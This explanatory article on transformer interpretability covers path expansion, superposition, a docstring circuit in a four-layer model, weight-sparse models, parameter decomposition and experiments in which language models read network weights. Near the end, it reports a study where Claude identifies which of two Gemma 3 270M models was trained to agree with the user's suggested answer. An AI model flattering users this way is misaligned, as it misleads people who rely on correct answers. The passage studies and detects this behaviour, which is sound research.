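The same contribution can raise the neuron's output by more than 2 or slightly lower it, so a table can't list one fixed value for a source token's effect on a logit through this neuron.

Freezing helps less with MLPs than with attention. For a given text, we could record the ratio of each neuron's output to its input and treat these ratios as constants. With the ratios on the diagonal of a matrix G, the path from the current token through the MLP becomes W_U W_out G W_in W_E, and the terms again add up exactly. But G, and therefore the whole table, changes from one position to the next, whereas a head's OV table stays the same everywhere. An MLP in a model of width 768 has 3,072 ratios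 at every position, each of which depends on the sum of all the paths into its neuron. Removing LayerNorm doesn't solve this, because GeLU remains.

In deeper models, path expansion still works between one set of neurons and the next. If x holds the outputs of one MLP's neurons, their contribution to the inputs of the next MLP's neurons is

(Id ⊗ W_in2 W_out1 + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_in2 W_OV^h W_out1) x

where h runs over the heads of the attention layer in between. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolution, the operation in image networks that gives a neuron a separate set of weights for each relative position of its inputs. Here there is a separate set for each head. If every head always attended at a fixed distance, the two operations would be identical.

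These tables connect neurons rather than tokens, so we can read them only if we know what each neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues hoped to work this out because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should make neurons more likely to have distinct meanings. But they made little progress except with a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. Some neurons also had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron may delete information from the stream, as some heads seem to do, and we can spot this from the weights without knowing what the information is.

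### How fast the number of paths grows

Depth causes trouble even without MLPs. Each layer of H heads multiplies the number of paths by 1 + H, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths from tokens to logits. An attention score in the last layer has even more terms, because any path through the earlier layers can supply the query and any other can supply the key. With 12 heads per layer, the numbers are:

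| Layers | Paths to the logits | Terms in a last-layer attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 |
| 4 | 28,561 | 4.8 million |
| 12 | 23 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The number of chains of a fixed length grows more slowly, with the square of the depth for two-head chains and the cube for three-head chains. Most paths probably contribute very little, but we can't tell from the weights alone which ones matter. Wang's comparison of every pair of components can find strong links but doesn't show what passes along them.

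Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads, which hardly mattered in their two-layer model, would matter more in larger ones. For example, if one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, together they could fetch the subject of the previous clause.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as whether the text is in French. Models seem to represent many features as directions in the stream. A 768-dimensional stream can hold at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the stream has dimensions.

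There is certainly pressure to do so. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have already written to the residual stream as it has dimensions, and the same number have yet to read from it.

The features interfere with each other. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other. Suppose we list how strongly a neuron reads each of 10,000 features, and one real connection has a strength of 0.1. More than 50 unrelated features would have entries at least that large by chance, so a single weight in such a model may reflect several functions, or none that matters.

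Token tables partly avoid this problem. The vocabulary's 50,000 tokens also share 768 dimensions, but W_E and W_U give the exact direction for each token. Nobody has a list of directions for the features that middle layers compute.

Superposition is one possible explanation for neurons that are hard to interpret. In a 2023 note added to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, co-author Chris Olah wrote that other researchers had found strong evidence that typical neurons respond to several unrelated things, but had also proposed competing theories.

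### A four-layer model that completes docstrings

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a model between the two-layer models and ordinary transformers. The model has no MLPs, so every connection is still a product of matrices and attention patterns. It has a 512-dimensional residual stream and was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code.

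A docstring is a description inside a Python function that often lists the function's arguments in order. Suppose the arguments are "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring already has lines for "load" and "size". After the next "param", the model should predict "files". The model predicted the correct argument in about 75% of cases.

The model could do this by counting lines, or by avoiding names it has already used twice. To isolate a third method, the researchers added extra names to the function definition, so that the model could get the right answer only by matching the previous argument. The model then succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 17% by chance.

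Call the first two documented arguments A and B, and the answer C. In the table, "1.4" means head 4 of layer 1, counting from zero:

| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1.4, then 2.0 | In the definition, carry the identity of B to the comma after it, then on to C |
| 0.2 and 1.4 | In the docstring, act as a previous-token head and an induction head, and bring the identity of B to the final "param" |
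| 3.0 and 3.6 | Attend from the final "param" to the position in the definition that also carries B, and copy C from there |

The path expansion suggests a direct test of the last step. Head 1.4 moves B in both places, so the table that compares the two copies for head 3.0 is

W_E^T (W_OV^1.4)^T W_QK^3.0 W_OV^2.0 W_OV^1.4 W_E

If the account is right, this table should match equal tokens. But it is one of a great many terms, and the researchers found the circuit by activation patching rather than by multiplying weights. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on an altered prompt. If the correct answer then loses its lead over the wrong ones, the component was carrying information that differed between the prompts. The researchers changed the answer, the other names in the definition and the names in the docstring in turn, and followed each piece of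 information from layer to layer.

Patching can also miss heads that contribute to the answer. Corrupting only one of two heads may have no effect if either is enough to produce the answer, and restoring only one in a corrupted run may have no effect if both are necessary. In a comment on their work, the researchers therefore recommend patching in both directions.

Some of the findings would be easy to miss in the weights. Head 1.4 acts as an induction head at "param", but at a comma it usually attends to the last few tokens. The present token doesn't fully determine the head's role. At the last comma of ", A B C ,", it attends to recent tokens, but if an equals sign replaces C, it behaves like an induction head.

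Head 0.4's attention scores are nearly constant, so its QK table would look almost empty. But a head can attend only to the current and earlier positions, so equal scores give each of them a weight of 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/20 at the twentieth. The size of the weights therefore depends on how far into the text the model is, and head 1.4 uses this information to attend more to the latest docstring line. Swapping the position vectors of A and B in the docstring hardly changed head 1.4's attention, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns did change it.

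Head 0.5 mostly transforms the embedding of the current token. Forcing it to attend only to its own position reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1, although patching its output could change that difference by up to 1.1. It therefore makes sense to add this head's contribution to W_E when computing the matching table, as the causal scrubbing results suggested for two-layer models.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads except 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 with their outputs on altered prompts, the model reached 42% accuracy. Keeping the original outputs of three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's accuracy. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy on these prompts to 72%. The researchers tested the list of heads this way, but did not test whether information passed between the heads only along the proposed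 connections.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

One can train a model to be easier to read instead of finding better ways to read a dense one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most weights to be exactly zero during training. This removes most of the possible paths and makes the coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, because rotating the stream would make zero weights nonzero.

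"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes a search for the smallest part of each model that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss. Disabling only the parts in a circuit sharply reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also describes training sparse models together with linear maps that translate between them and an existing dense model, which might allow a sparse model to explain a dense one.

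The weights in a small circuit for one task may not have a single meaning across all texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for individual MLP weights. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large text sample and found the positions where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules to describe these positions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

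To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then everywhere except where it did not apply:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the intact model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and the other two are the losses with the weight restored only where the rule applies and only where it doesn't. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it where the rule applies gives 2.3401, and restoring it elsewhere gives 2.3408, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. A random rule that applies to half of all positions would score about 0.5.

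They tested the code model by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in which about 99% of the weights are zero, and a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories. The small language model Pythia-70m served as another dense comparison. The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
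|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but the rates under the strict test are 15.0% and 9.6%. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models, so the advantage of sparse models is more certain than any particular percentage.

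One neuron in the code model shows what this adds to a description of the whole neuron. It responds to numbers and has only nine non-zero input weights, several of which respond to different kinds of number, including those with one, two and three digits. Another weight, which affects closing quotation marks, scored −0.98 with rules that could look only at the current token and 0.83 with rules that could look back eight tokens. The earlier tokens help because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string.

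These rules describe when a weight matters, and finding them requires running the model. They don't describe what the weight computes, so they don't replace a reading such as "this head copies the attended token". Many of the weights that failed may have a clear function that depends on grammar or meaning, which short rules about tokens can't express.

### Splitting dense weights into components

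Parameter decomposition keeps the dense model but changes the units of analysis. It writes the weights as a sum of learned components and looks for a split in which only a few components matter for any particular input. Consider this small matrix:

[3, 1], [1, 3] = 2 · [1, 1], [1, 1] + 1 · [1, −1], [−1, 1]

The first component responds to the sum of two inputs and the second to their difference. Every entry of the original matrix mixes the two components, so no single entry shows what either one does. If a text makes the two inputs equal, the second component contributes nothing.

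A matrix can be split into a sum of components in infinitely many ways. The singular value decomposition chooses a split by requiring perpendicular directions, whereas parameter decomposition uses the model's behaviour on data to choose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim discuss three versions of parameter decomposition, APD, SPD and L3D. They think that learned components may correspond to recognisable functions in dense models even though individual weights don't, but they see a risk that the components reflect the procedure's goal rather than the model's own computation. Their own method avoids that risk because it tests the weights as training left them, although it succeeds mainly in sparse models.

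### Language models as readers of weights

Even when the products are readable, someone has to choose which to compute. In 2026, researchers began giving this work to language models. Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the copying heads of three small transformers from their weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, new networks, and grading rules fixed in advance.

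Kundu trained three character-level transformers, one each on Python code, romaji (Japanese in Latin letters) and English. Each had four layers, six heads per layer and a 384-dimensional residual stream. He then removed the embedding, the position vectors, the final normalisation and the unembedding, which left about 7.1 million parameters with no information about which character was which.

Claude could run calculations on these numbers in Python, but it was not allowed to pass any input through the network, not even random vectors. It had to name the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the training language. Kundu made five attempts per network and separately measured each head's behaviour by running the complete models on repeated random characters. The table shows the sets of heads that Claude named most often:

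| Training text | Induction heads, measured / named | Previous-token heads, measured / named | Correct language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 / 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 | 0.3, 2.0 / 0.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Romaji | 3.2 / 3.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 of 5 |
| English | 3.3 / 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5 of 5 |

Claude included the measured induction head in all 15 attempts, but often named others as well. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed heads and false alarms, was 0.70. In the Python model, naming four heads when only one was correct gives an F1 of 0.4. Every head that Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out, so part of the error came from the choice of cutoff.

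For previous-token heads, the average F1 was 0.78. Claude never found the strongest one, head 2.0 in the Python model, because it concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. On the language question, Claude answered "English" every time, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it could recognise English. It noticed that the Python model used 75 to 100 directions for its characters, while the other two used 26 to 38, but it took both results as signs of English.

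This difference makes sense given how induction works. A product such as W_QK2 W_OV1 can match any character with itself without revealing which character it is. The names of the characters are in the embedding and unembedding, which Kundu had removed. Claude computed QK and OV products, composition scores and their random baselines, much as Elhage and colleagues did, and an audit of all 15 transcripts found no attempt to run the network. But Claude used the term "K-composition" every time, so the experiment shows that it could apply a published method but doesn't show that it could invent one.

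In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude received the weights of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One version had learned to agree with the user's suggested answer, and the other had learned to answer correctly. This time Claude also had the embedding and the vocabulary. It tried three such pairs twice each, and identified the agreeable version all six times by looking for OV circuits that copied answer labels such as "A" or "3".

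From the weights alone, Claude was less successful at locating the difference. None of the heads it named passed Kundu's test, which required the head to pay much more attention to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. When Claude could also inspect attention patterns, the heads it named passed in all six attempts. Failing the test doesn't prove the readings from weights wrong, because the test measures attention and those readings concerned what the heads copied. Kundu did not disable the heads to check the readings. The six correct answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only three pairs.

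Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap between calculation and meaning in small image classifiers. Claude was given their weights as text and had no tools. For one network, trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, it correctly found that the output weights divided the ten classes into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still found the two groups but named the outputs as if they were in the usual order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. Most of these results come from single runs.

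Specialised training may help. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, language models that other researchers trained to read weights. These models reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers they had not seen, with ordinary code handling the operations that involve no weights. A prediction of a network's output is easier to check than an explanation of its heads, because one can run the network and compare.
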